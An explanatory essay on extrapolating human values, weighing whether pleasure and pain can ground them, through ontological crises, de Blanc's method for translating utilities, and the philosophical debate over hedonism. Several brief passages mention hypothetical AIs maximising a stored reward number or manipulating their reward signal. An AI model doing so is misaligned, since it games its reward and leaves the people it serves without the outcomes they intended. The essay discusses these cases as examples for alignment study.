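# Grounding extrapolated human values in pleasure and pain

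## What it means to extrapolate values, and why someone would start from pleasure and pain

To extrapolate a person's values is to work out what that person would want if they knew more, reasoned better and understood themselves better. In moral philosophy, some writers hold that what is right depends on what this improved version of the person would want. In artificial intelligence research, the same idea is one answer to what a very powerful machine should do on people's behalf. Extrapolation is difficult in both fields because people express much of what they value in terms of things they believe to exist, and some of those beliefs are false. A few writers therefore propose starting from pleasure and pain, which a person can feel even if their beliefs about the world are wrong, and basing the person's other values on them.

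### From orange juice to coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains extrapolation with an example. A friend asks a helper for orange juice. The refrigerator has none, but it does have lemonade, so the helper brings that, guessing that the friend would have asked for it after looking inside. The helper has corrected one belief in a model of the friend's mind and worked out what the corrected mind would request, which is the friend's extrapolated volition.

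Besides giving people information, a helper could offer them arguments and self-knowledge. Someone set on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might stop if a printout of their emotions showed mostly bitterness towards people who wear them. Yudkowsky therefore extrapolates what people would value if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better, with some added self-control.

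In the simplest case, the extrapolation is a calculation. In *Constructing volition*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2003) supposed that a person gives each outcome x a utility U(x) and expects x to follow an action a with probability P(x|a), while x really follows a with frequency F(x|a). The person chooses the action with the highest sum of U(x)P(x|a) over the outcomes. Their volition is the action with the highest sum of U(x)F(x|a). In an example from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Suppose he is 80% sure the diamond is in A, and that a diamond is worth 1 to him and an empty box 0. Using his own probabilities, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.2, so he chooses A. Using the true frequencies, A scores 0 and B scores 1, so his volition is B.

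The 2004 essay applies this to a much larger request, which is the goal engineers should give a machine far more intelligent than any person if they could make it pursue whatever they chose. A simple goal can go badly wrong. For example, a machine trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A richer list of goals would permanently commit the machine to the opinions of whoever wrote the list. In his later account, Yudkowsky imagines the ancient Greeks asking such a machine for glorious deaths in battle.

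Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which a machine would work out what humanity would want with more knowledge and faster thinking, if people had grown up further together and "were more the people we wished we were". The machine would act where different people's extrapolated wishes converge, and it would extrapolate and interpret those wishes in the way people wish it to.

Fred's diamond illustrates knowing more. To illustrate thinking faster, Yudkowsky describes someone who wants to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and who would see a much simpler way after another week of thought. The clause about the people we wish we were applies when Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he thinks is never a reason to kill. A Fred with less hatred would look back in horror, so the extrapolation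 leaves the killing out. The extrapolation also includes growing up together because people change one another's minds, and extrapolating a person alone in a padded cell would give the wrong result. Agreement between people is a matter of degree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

Yudkowsky also wanted to measure how far to trust a result. He used "spread" for unpredictability, "muddle" for self-contradiction, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Distance should weaken a command to do something more than a warning against doing something. If our remote future selves came to prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, that would be some reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but a poor reason to make anyone eat them. A conclusion that all of a person's values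 come down to pleasure and pain might be quite distant in this sense, so the same caution would apply.

### How a value can depend on a world model

The 2003 formula corrects a person's probabilities but leaves their utilities unchanged. This works for Fred because diamonds exist and because he would still find the concept of a diamond useful if he were better informed. Other values may refer to things that don't exist, or depend on concepts that a better-informed person would drop.

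A world model is a person's or machine's picture of what exists and how it behaves. Much of that picture is inferred rather than sensed directly. Eyes register light, for example, and the mind infers trees, cars and other people. In *The Pointers Problem*, AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls these inferred things latent variables and argues that human values are mostly about them. A person who wants a stranger to be happy wants the happiness itself, not just a convincing smile. Someone can care about the happiness of ghosts in the same way, even though ghosts don't exist. An assistant that adopts this person's world model will make bad predictions, but a better model will contain nothing for the value to be about.

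In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, the computer engineer Wei Dai describes a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its world model contains coins, furniture and pets, and its goals refer to these. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The new model is more accurate, but it contains no item labelled "coin", so the goal function receives inputs it cannot use and the robot crashes. De Blanc (2011) named this kind of breakdown an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

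The coin case could be repaired, with patience, by describing coins as arrangements of particles, but the ghost case could not, because ghosts aren't real. Wentworth thinks many ordinary concepts are like coins in this respect. "Tree", for example, refers to a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and even an alien with a very different world model could recognise it. Wei Dai is less confident about the concepts morality depends on, such as the self and other people. He thinks humans get by because they keep their everyday model and consult physics only when they need it, so they never have to say which patterns of particles make up a person or a pain.

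### Hedonism, felt pleasure and reward

Hedonism about value is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* explains "in itself" by contrast with money, which is good only for what it can buy. Hedonists about value think friendship and knowledge are likewise good only because of the pleasure they bring or the pain they prevent. A particular pleasure can still be bad on balance if it leads to enough pain later, as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette notes in *Precis of The Feeling of Value*. Philosophers use "pleasure" and "pain" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* counts relief, gratitude and tranquillity as pleasures, and boredom, grief and remorse as pains.

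Psychological hedonism is the claim that people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain. Jeremy Bentham asserted both this and the view that pleasure is the only good in the first two sentences of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, and readers have confused the two ever since. Neither entails the other. Someone could believe that people pursue only pleasure and find this regrettable, or believe that pleasure is the only good while granting that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade wants to save his comrades rather than to feel a last moment of satisfaction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports very little support today for the strong form of psychological hedonism, on which these desires govern all behaviour. A case for building on pleasure and pain is therefore stronger if it doesn't depend on that claim.

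Hedonic signals are also easy to confuse with reward signals. A hedonic signal is a felt pleasure or pain, taken as data about value. A reward signal is the brain's internal training signal, which may or may not be felt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries an action, receives a number, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high numbers become more likely. A program can learn chess this way, but few people think it enjoys winning. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* describes human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which in reinforcement learning is an estimate of future reward. That description leaves open which parts of the process are felt. Confusing the signal with what it stands for can be harmful in a machine. In one of Yudkowsky's examples from 2004, an AI's fixed aim is a "reward button"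 that people press when the AI pleases them. The AI might fill the solar system with ever larger stored numbers for its total reward, without anyone necessarily feeling pleasure.

Extrapolated volition does not itself imply hedonism of either kind, though Yudkowsky appeals to pleasure in one example. He considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. These preferences are circular, so the person has no top choice. One of his suggestions is to find out which slice the person would enjoy most, measured in neurotransmitters, and offer that. But he also says that giving pepperoni to a vegetarian would be unhelpful, even if it would taste best to them. He uses enjoyment to choose when a person's preferences don't settle the matter, but not to override a conviction. A hedonist about value would have to justify the conviction by the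 pleasure it leads to, or give it up.

### The argument in five premises

The fullest statement of the case comes from Jonatas Müller, in *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*. His target was the thesis, due to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller thought that a sufficiently intelligent being would see through most goals and keep only good and bad feelings. He runs several steps together, and the first two are clearer in Wentworth and Wei Dai. Separated and put in order, they are these:

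1. Most of a person's values presuppose that certain facts hold or that certain things exist.
2. A better world model may turn out not to contain those facts or things.
3. A felt pleasure or pain presupposes nothing that a better world model could remove.
4. What no such correction can remove is the right foundation for a person's values.
5. One can rebuild the rest of the person's values from that foundation.

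Müller supports the third premise by supposing that we might be living in a virtual world inside an alien universe with different physical laws. A man in such a world who kisses a woman may be kissing computer data, yet the good feeling the kiss gives him is real. The idea is old. The Cyrenaics, followers of Aristippus in the fourth century BCE, ranked present bodily pleasure above every other good, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they did so because it was what they could be surest of. The premise covers only one's own feelings. We can only infer other people's pains, and Wei Dai says that in a world model they look rather like a tag attached to a person. Müller concedes the difference. He illustrates it by giving one's own feelings a certainty of 100% and physical theories 95%, and allows that a person might therefore count their own experiences for slightly more.

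The fourth premise infers authority from certainty. Müller says in his comments that we can be wrong to want something but not to like it. A man who wants a new flavour of ice cream, tries it and is sick was wrong to want it, but nothing comparable could show that he was wrong to like a flavour while he was enjoying it. Müller concludes that values with no such backing are errors of the sort that extrapolation is meant to remove. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects this type of argument, which he calls "meta-ethical hedonism". Such arguments claim that we have direct access to the goodness of pleasure and the badness of pain, and that we lack such access for any other candidate value.

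The fifth premise has at least two readings. For Müller, learning, peace and a long life still matter as means to good feelings, and he would judge each by how well it produces them. Survival, for example, has positive value in a paradise and negative value in a hell. On this reading, rebuilding a person's values from pleasure and pain may change them, perhaps drastically. *Volition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the other reading. It defines what an agent wants as the greatest total of pleasure minus pain from birth to expected death, and explains patience, sacrifice and cooperation as strategies for achieving that total. On this reading, the aim is to recover the values people already act on, and the argument relies on psychological hedonism.

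The first premise, about what people's values refer to, and the second, about what will survive further inquiry, are both factual. The third is also factual as stated, since it is only the claim that the feeling occurs and depends on nothing doubtful. But Müller usually also means that the goodness of a pleasure is part of what one feels, which is a claim about value. The fourth premise is entirely about value. A commenter named Carl made this clear when he asked Müller what the standard of error was and why anyone should be moved by it. He pointed out that one could as well count every activity that fails to maximise reproductive fitness as a mistake, and that facts about feelings do not determine which standard to use. The fifth premise is factual if rebuilding means recovering the values a person has, but it is about value if rebuilding means deciding which of them the person ought to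 keep.

### The steps of the procedure

Carrying out the proposal would require the following steps, roughly in this order. Most of the later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, the question of what counts as a pleasure has to be settled before pleasures can be usefully added up.

1. List the person's values with what each presupposes, and work out which of them a better world model would refute. Put pleasure and pain through the same test.
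2. Decide whether the feeling of pleasure shows that pleasure is good, or shows only that it exists and that people are drawn to it.
3. Ask whether evolution explains away the belief that pleasure is good. Anyone who discards other values because of where they came from has to examine this one on the same terms.
4. Choose which signal counts: the felt quality of an experience, the brain's reward signal, or the pull towards a thing, which can come apart from the enjoyment of it.
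5. Settle how to add up pleasures and pains over a life, and whether to count those of other minds. Müller gets from his own feelings to everyone's by arguing that personal identity is an illusion, which is a large further premise.
6. Work back from what the person's brain rewards to the particular things they value, such as friends, work or a place.
7. Compare the result with what people choose and endorse, including their answers to the experience machine, an imagined device for lifelong pleasure that *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* puts to anyone who says that pleasure is all people want.
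8. If a machine is to act on the result, decide whether human motivation is definite and stable enough to serve as its target.

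## Testing which values a better world model would refute

Müller argues for building on pleasure and pain by comparing them with a person's other values. To check the comparison, someone has to apply the same test to both.

### The test

The tester takes one of a person's values and writes down what it is about and what must exist or be true for it to make sense. They then correct the person's world model on each of those points and look for the thing the person cared about. If the better model still contains it, the value carries over. If the model contains only one or more similar things, the person has to redefine the value. If it contains nothing similar, the value no longer refers to anything.

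People's choices are a poor guide to what their values presuppose. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide, but nothing in the pictures draws attention to it. The person ranks this world about level with a similar one that has no genocide, even though they would prefer the world without it. They care about a latent variable, and the pictures leave out the evidence for it. A summary of Wentworth's argument, *the pointers problem distilled*, concludes that a machine guided only by such rankings would treat suffering as acceptable whenever people couldn't see it.

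A tester can find the hidden variables by changing something the person can't observe while keeping everything they can observe the same. If the person would mind the change once they learned of it, the value depends on what changed.

### Four values

A believer may want above all to serve God. This presupposes that God exists and has wishes, and for some believers also that God's wishes make actions right or wrong. People dispute whether a better world model would include God, but if it did not, there would be no God to serve. LessWrong's entry *ontological crisis* gives loss of faith as a clear human example of a crisis in which someone's goals become obsolete or even meaningless and they have to reconstruct their preferences. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai doubts that this crisis is severe, pointing out that a world of gods, oneself, other people and matter is very like the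 same world with the number of gods set to zero. A former believer can still care about other people, who appear in both models. One commenter thought the loss would be much greater for someone who derives every duty from the rule that we ought to do what God wants, because they would have no duties left without it.

The survival of a lasting self is harder to classify. Someone who wants to survive may assume that a single thing persists from their birth to their death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* contrasts this sort of view with John Locke's, which most readers take to mean that a person today is the same as an earlier person if they remember the earlier person's experiences. If the better model contains only relations like memory, someone who wants to survive can redefine survival as the continuation of those relations. But memories fade, so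 survival then becomes a matter of degree.

In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo considers how accepting the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree would affect two people's values. A utilitarian, who cares about everyone's pleasure, would keep nearly the same values. An egoist, who cares only about their own pleasure, would no longer have one future self to care about, so a reasonable egoist would start to give some weight to the experiences of people who are "partially them". Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, goes further and argues that personal identity is unimportant in morality. Although the egoist values only pleasure, a better world model would change that value because caring about their "own" pleasure presupposes a self.

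A friend's real affection is a hidden variable. Most people would mind if the affection turned out to be fake, even if the friend's behaviour stayed the same. Valuing real affection therefore presupposes that the friend has a mind and that the friend's attitudes are more than behaviour. A better psychology would probably still include lasting concern for another person, though it might show that this concern has no sharp boundary with habit or self-interest. The value would then carry over, with some redefinition of borderline cases. Finding out that one friend was pretending would be painful, but it would correct a belief about that friend without removing affection from the world model.

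Wanting relief from pain looks least likely to be refuted when the pain is one's own and is happening now. Someone in Müller's virtual world whose leg hurts would still want the pain to stop. Wanting relief for other people assumes more, because their pain is a hidden variable, like a friend's affection. Wanting relief for oneself next year assumes some connection between the present person and the later one.

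Examples like these may make the test look easier than it is. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes writers on the subject for usually choosing cases where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. A general method would also have to work in cases where this is not obvious.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc proposed a way to calculate the translation. An agent has assigned utilities to the states of an old model and now believes a new one. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each new state back to the old states it might correspond to, with a probability for each. The utility of a new state s is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

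U_new(s) = Σ φ(o|s) U_old(o), summed over the old states o.

Suppose someone's old model of a friendship has only two states. In state A the friend's affection is real, which is worth 1, and in state B the friend is pretending, which is worth 0. A better psychological model replaces these with three states.

| New state | Probability that it corresponds to A | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| The friend cares about the person for their own sake | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |
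| The friend acts partly from care and partly from habit | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |
| The friend mostly hopes to gain something | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 |

The person can still make choices with these numbers. For instance, moving from the third state to the second is worth 0.4, and so is moving from the second to the first.

Now suppose that the new model contains nothing like the difference between A and B. No new state resembles A more than it resembles B, so every row gets 0.5. Every action then has an expected utility of 0.5, and the value gives no reason to prefer one action to another. The same would be true if every row were 0.2, since only differences between the rows can guide a choice. The person can still choose based on any other values they have, because adding 0.5 to every option doesn't change the ranking of the options. If this was their only value, they have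 no basis for choosing.

The probabilities in the table are invented, and most of de Blanc's paper is about how to find real ones. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. The agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent observes something that depends on the new state. He requires φ to depend on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. φ should match the states one to one if the models have the same structure, and come close to doing so if their structures are nearly the same.

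To find such a map, de Blanc also looks for a second map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse. The two maps should let each model simulate the other. For example, the agent could predict the result of an action in the new model by translating its state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. The prediction should be close to what the new model gives directly. De Blanc wants the same to hold in the other direction, and he wants the two models to predict similar observations. He chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make this sum as small as possible:

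Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(S₁ ‖ S₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(S₀ ‖ S₁φ⁻¹)

Here Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states after action x, S holds the probabilities of each observation in each state, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean old and new. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in the two observation terms, which gives matrices of the wrong shape. The terms above follow his explanation in words.)

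De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and the best map matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It matched the new middle cell to the old second and third cells with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated utility is 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, which preserves the original goal. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the second of the five cells and 0.503 to the middle one.

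The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached the end. De Blanc's method matches states by how they behave and what the agent observes in them. If real and pretended affection produced exactly the same behaviour forever, the model's structure would give no reason to match a new state to one rather than the other. Values about hidden variables can therefore be the hardest to translate.

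De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) summarises his paper as saying that small changes to a model should change the utilities only slightly. De Blanc sets this as a requirement for a good translation and shows that his method meets it in one small example, in which a cell is added to a corridor. Going from everyday objects to particle physics is a much larger change.

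### Whether people lose values or redefine them

Ngo later asked which human values would remain stable as people's concepts improved, and worried that not many would. He thinks people learn most of their values as rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which evolution produced as rough proxies for reproductive success. Rules of thumb tend to use messy concepts with a limited range. For example, someone who disapproves of betting may learn that every decision under uncertainty is a kind of bet. They could still avoid casinos, but they couldn't live without betting.

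Happiness was one of the concepts that worried him. *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014) found that when people played a game with uncertain rewards, their happiness from moment to moment depended on their recent expectations and on how far results differed from them, not on how much they had earned so far. The pattern held in a replication with 18,420 people. Daswani and Leike (2015) propose defining happiness for artificial learners in a similar way, as the difference between the value the learner gets and the value it expected. On that definition, a learner with accurate expectations would have an average happiness of zero. This is a problem for extrapolating a person by giving them better information, because the better informed they became, the less happiness of this kind they would have. One commenter objected that he is reliably happy when he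 listens to his favourite singers, although their singing doesn't surprise him. The 2014 study measured changes in mood over a short game, which is weak evidence that happiness consists of surprise.

Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, rejected the idea that a better model destroys values. In his view, people who learned that human beings are collections of atoms, without immortal souls, kept valuing human beings but redefined what they valued. He expects that in every case either something in the new model corresponds to what the person valued, or the person really valued something that went along with it, such as the sense of purpose that comes with faith, or the value was only a means to something else. He compares a believer who loses faith to a boy who comes home expecting a cake and learns that his mother was too busy to bake one. The boy still values cake, and he might bake one himself.

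The reply works well for souls and people, but less well for God. Others in the discussion pointed out that a missing cake doesn't affect the value of anything else, while some believers think God is what makes other things good. One participant said that a committed believer would not regard their future atheist self as a legitimate heir. Ruthenis also suggested that "values" might mean whatever survives such changes. That would make his claim true by definition, but it wouldn't help a tester predict what a particular person will care about afterwards.

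A person may also be able to redefine a value in several ways. *Science-informed normativity* describes two people who both make sacrifices to avoid coercing others. Both come to think of themselves as made up of many smaller agents that care about different things, such as career, relationships and morality. They must then decide whether the moral part is coercing the other parts when it makes them feel guilty. One decides that only coercion of other people counts, while the other decides that inner coercion counts too and stops letting the moral part coerce the rest. Their values were almost the same at the start, and both redefinitions seem reasonable. Ngo therefore thinks it more useful to ask how far people's values converge or diverge as their world models improve than to ask whether there are moral facts.

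The researcher Stuart Armstrong works on this problem under the name "concept extrapolation", which means extending a concept to situations where the model behind it fails. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says that some concepts have a single successor. Newtonian energy became relativistic energy, for example, with a clear continuity between them. Temperature has at least two successors: the physicist's quantity, which is the rate at which energy changes with entropy, and how hot or cold something feels. People had little reason to separate these before they had a theory of heat.

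Armstrong also describes a test for image classifiers in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad". A machine trained on these images could be learning to recognise either the faces or the words, and it's impossible to tell which from the training images alone. When given a smiling face labelled "sad", the machine should produce both interpretations as candidates. Any image contains hundreds of such features, and only new data can show which of them occur separately. If the same is true of human values, nobody can list all the possible successors of a value in advance.

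Contraception separated sex from having children in this way. The two had usually gone together, and people who had never needed to choose between them might have disagreed about which mattered. Looking back, many of us would say that the enjoyment of sex was valuable by itself, but we may have made that judgement afterwards rather than inherited it from our ancestors. Armstrong says that there is no true essence of human values for the extrapolation to find, but he thinks that people sometimes extrapolate well, and gives the example of the step from "all men are created equal" to votes for women.

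### What the test shows about pain

Müller's third premise was that a felt pleasure or pain presupposes nothing that a better world model could remove. This can mean that the feeling occurs whatever the world turns out to be like, or that the word "pain" picks out a single natural kind, a category that reflects a real division in nature, as "gold" does and "weed" does not. Müller's virtual world supports the first reading, if we leave aside for now whether people can be mistaken about their own feelings. It doesn't support the second, just as someone holding a yellow lump can be sure it is there without knowing which other yellow lumps are made of the same stuff.

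A foundation for values needs both claims, because people make choices about future feelings and about the feelings of others. A doctor who wants to reduce pain has to know which patients are in pain, so the doctor needs a rule that goes beyond their own experience. Wei Dai argues that nobody can say which patterns of particles make up a pain. When a commenter requested a real case in which this causes trouble, Dai asked when a fetus or baby becomes able to feel pain that matters morally, and whether animals can. Someone replied that the badness increases gradually as the fetus develops, and saw no crisis. But even a gradual scale needs some quantity that increases along it, and the person who replied didn't say what that was.

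We tolerate this sort of vagueness in most concepts. As one participant in the same discussion observed, it seldom matters whether a marble carving of an apple counts as an apple. Vagueness about pain matters much more, especially if every other value will depend on pain. Wei Dai thinks the everyday model would fail badly in a future where people have many copies of themselves running on unfamiliar hardware, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries. Two people equally certain of their own pains could disagree completely about how much pain such a world contained.

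Pain may also have more than one successor, as temperature does. An injury, the unpleasant feeling and the urge to make it stop usually come together, so people can use one word for all of them. If a better model separates them, a hedonist can reply that the unpleasant feeling was always the part that mattered. That choice is reasonable, but other people can't observe the feeling. To find it in a newborn or an animal, the tester has to rely on behaviour or brain activity, and so needs a theory of how these relate to the feeling, which a better world model could overturn.

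De Blanc mentions that an agent could avoid ontological crises if its utility depended only on its percepts, the signals it receives, because the set of possible signals stays the same whatever model the agent adopts. This resembles the hedonist's proposal. De Blanc finds it unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The agent might learn to manipulate the signal instead. A hedonist can answer that feelings matter in themselves and so aren't proxies. This answer works best for an agent that cares only about its own feelings. Someone else's pain isn't one of the agent's percepts, so an agent that cares about it has to represent it in its model. Even for the agent's own feelings, the set of possible signals stays the same only because de Blanc assumes that the agent's sensors never change, and he lists replacing them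 among the problems he hasn't solved.

Wei Dai allows that there may be no satisfactory translation. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness and would accept only a principled translation, which may not exist because evolution put our everyday model together piecemeal. A commenter thought it more likely that too many translations would fit. Another possibility is to let people's own preferences decide. Ngo had suggested that a complete understanding of minds might have no use for the concept of happiness. Someone replied that happiness, unlike the Tooth Fairy, is part of useful models of human beings, and that he would not want anyone to work out his preferences with a model that left it out. This gives a reason to keep happiness in the model, but the reason is a preference about how to be understood, which isn't itself a pleasure or a pain.

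A strict hedonist has more to lose from a failed translation than most people. One of Ruthenis's critics imagined a robot that values only good experiences and then discovers that neither it nor anything else in its universe has experiences. The robot would have no reason to choose one future over another, while someone who had also valued knowledge or fairness would still have some. Ruthenis accepted this and said that such a universe would be worthless to such an agent.

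## Deciding whether the feeling itself shows that pleasure is good and pain is bad

Someone who touches a hot stove can be certain that it hurts and still ask whether the pain is bad and gives them any reason to act. Müller, Rawlette and the philosopher Neil Sinhababu each argue that people can learn from the feeling itself that pleasure is good and pain is bad. If they are right, pleasure and pain have a kind of support that a person's other values lack.

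### Three versions of the argument

Müller's version, in *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, is the simplest:

1. People feel some experiences directly as good and others directly as bad.
2. What people feel directly is more certain than what they infer.
3. People only infer that anything else is good or bad.
4. So the goodness and badness of feelings is the most certain value there is, and every other value needs to be justified by its connection to them.

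He adds that nothing could matter in a universe that never contained a conscious being. Molten rock at the centre of the Earth, for example, has no interests. Many people would agree, but this supports his conclusion less than it seems to, because friendship and knowledge also need conscious beings. Someone who values them for their own sake can therefore agree that an unconscious universe would be worthless.

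Rawlette makes a stronger claim about what goodness is. In 80,000 Hours' *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*, an interview, she says that most hedonists think pleasure has a certain feel and that whatever has this feel is good. She thinks that goodness is the feel. Someone enjoying a warm bath is experiencing goodness itself, which she also calls "ought-to-be-ness". She argues as follows:

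1. Intrinsic goodness is the felt quality that pleasures share, and people get their concept of goodness from feeling it.
2. People can't be mistaken about the felt qualities of their present experience.
3. So a person who feels pleasure knows that something good is happening.

To support the claim about concepts, Rawlette imagines beings that have never felt pleasure or pain. They might still want and seek things, but she thinks they would lack our concept of intrinsic goodness, because they would never have experienced anything that justified a desire. To support the claim about mistakes, she compares pleasure to colour. A painting that looks red may not be red, but the viewer is certainly having an experience of redness. In the same way, she argues, a viewer could be wrong in thinking that the painting is valuable in itself, but not in thinking that their enjoyment of it is.

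Sinhababu doesn't need introspection to be infallible. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, begins with a sceptical argument about morality and then looks for a belief that survives it:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is wrong.
2. Fundamental moral disagreement is widespread, so moral error is widespread too.
3. When there is widespread error about a topic, we should keep only those beliefs about it that come from reliable processes.
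4. The processes behind nearly all moral beliefs are unreliable.
5. Phenomenal introspection, which means looking inward to see what an experience is like, is reliable, and it produces the belief that pleasure is good.
6. So we should keep this belief and whatever follows from it, and give up our other moral beliefs.

Sinhababu illustrates how deep the disagreement goes with a scene near the end of the *Odyssey*. Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors, and Homer treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. To those who might blame such differences on mistakes about non-moral facts, Sinhababu replies that people often adopt factual beliefs to suit their morals. For example, someone who feels justified in eating meat readily believes that the animals don't suffer much.

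Elsewhere, Sinhababu measures the reliability of a process by its truth ratio, the proportion of true beliefs among those it produces. If people give incompatible answers to a question, at most one answer is right, so the truth ratio on that question can't exceed the share of people who give the most popular answer. That limit is 0.5 when people split into two equal camps and 0.9 when 90% of them agree. The argument therefore depends on how evenly people divide on fundamental questions, and Sinhababu accepts that he has no precise way to measure this.

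For the positive half of his argument, he asks the reader to look at a lemon. A person can recognise by introspection that their experience of yellow is bright, and they can recognise in the same way that a pleasure is good. He extends this to other people without relying on Müller's claim that personal identity is an illusion. If someone else has exactly the same pleasure as I do, theirs must have the same intrinsic properties as mine, so it must also be good.

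### From "this feels bad" to "this is bad"

"Good" can describe how an experience feels, or it can mean that the experience is worth having or promoting. Carlsmith thinks the argument from direct experience moves between these meanings without justification. He imagines a nihilist, who thinks nothing is good or bad, agreeing that pleasure feels good and that nobody could be wrong about this, but adding that "feels good" only describes the experience. Müller points out that even masochists don't regularly put their hands into boiling water. The nihilist could agree with that too, since it only describes how people behave.

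Whether a hedonist can answer the nihilist depends on what goodness is. Non-naturalists think that no description of the natural world includes goodness. Carlsmith counts as natural anything about how things are rather than how they ought to be, so a feeling is natural even if it isn't physical. On the standard non-naturalist view, goodness has no effects. So if eating bricks had been good and pleasure had not, pleasure would have felt the same and people would still have believed it was good. Their belief doesn't depend on which things are actually good, even though they are directly aware of pleasure.

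One reply is that people know about goodness through rational intuition, perhaps the same faculty through which they know about mathematics. But a hedonist's opponents can appeal to rational intuition too. Carlsmith tells a story about Phoebe, who has formally refused ever to enter a machine that would give her a more pleasant but illusory life. Her neighbour Allan drugs her and puts her in one anyway. Another neighbour, Wendell, sees this and has a strong intuition that Allan has wronged her, however much pleasure she now feels. If people can know through rational intuition that pleasure is good, Wendell could know in the same way that Allan acted wrongly.

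A hedonist could instead claim that we know by introspection that pleasure is good. Carlsmith suggests how the argument might go: we are directly aware of pleasure, this awareness includes all of pleasure's properties, and one of those properties is being good. But there is little reason to believe that we are directly aware of all of pleasure's properties. A pleasure may occur on a Tuesday or depend on a particular chemical in the brain, and nobody learns either fact by introspection. We can plausibly claim to know directly only what the pleasure is like, and non-naturalists themselves say that goodness is a further property. Sinhababu's comparison with yellow doesn't help them, because brightness is part of what an experience of yellow is like.

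The best answer for a non-naturalist may be to admit that this access is mysterious and point out that we already accept something similar. If consciousness isn't physical, it is hard to explain why we say we are conscious, since physical events in our brains cause our speech. Most people still believe they know about their own consciousness. Carlsmith takes this answer seriously and calls it the "mystery view". But he notes that mathematics raises a similar puzzle, so people may have mysterious access to several kinds of truth. He sees no reason why this access would include the goodness of pleasure but not the wrongness of what Allan did.

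Naturalists think that goodness is part of the natural world, so they have much less trouble explaining how we could know about it. If goodness is pleasantness, a person can detect it by feeling pleasure. But naturalists still need a reason to believe that goodness is pleasantness, and Carlsmith objects that direct awareness of pleasure doesn't give them one. His example is Rawlette's view that pleasure has a special feel, which people know directly, and that "goodness" means this feel. The case for pleasure being good then depends almost entirely on the claim about meaning, which nobody can check just by feeling pleasure.

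Rawlette's claim about meaning also raises difficulties. The philosopher G. E. Moore observed that someone can understand the word "pleasure" perfectly well and still ask whether pleasure is good, which would be strange if the two words meant the same. Rawlette has to say that people contradict themselves if they say a pleasure is in no way good. She also has to explain why people call so many other things good. As Carlsmith reconstructs her explanation, people mistake their feelings for features of the outside world, much as they think redness is in the tomato rather than in their experience of it.

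Suppose Wendell accepts all this. He learns that "my bath was good" means that it was pleasant, which he already knew, and that the word "bad" doesn't strictly apply to what happened to Phoebe. He has learned nothing about Phoebe or Allan, and he may want to free her as much as before. This matters for extrapolation because a new definition of "good" might change how Wendell describes his values without changing the values. Accepting Müller's remark that good feelings have positive value by definition might have the same effect.

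A naturalist can avoid relying on definitions. Chemists found that water is H₂O by investigating it, not by analysing the word, and Sinhababu thinks that people can discover in a similar way that goodness is pleasure. His later version of the argument, which Sinhababu, in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, calls the Universality Argument, has three premises:

1. Something is good if and only if it should please every possible being that has moral feelings.
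2. Something should please a being if and only if it makes that being's pleasure accurate.
3. Something makes every such being's pleasure accurate if and only if it is itself pleasure.

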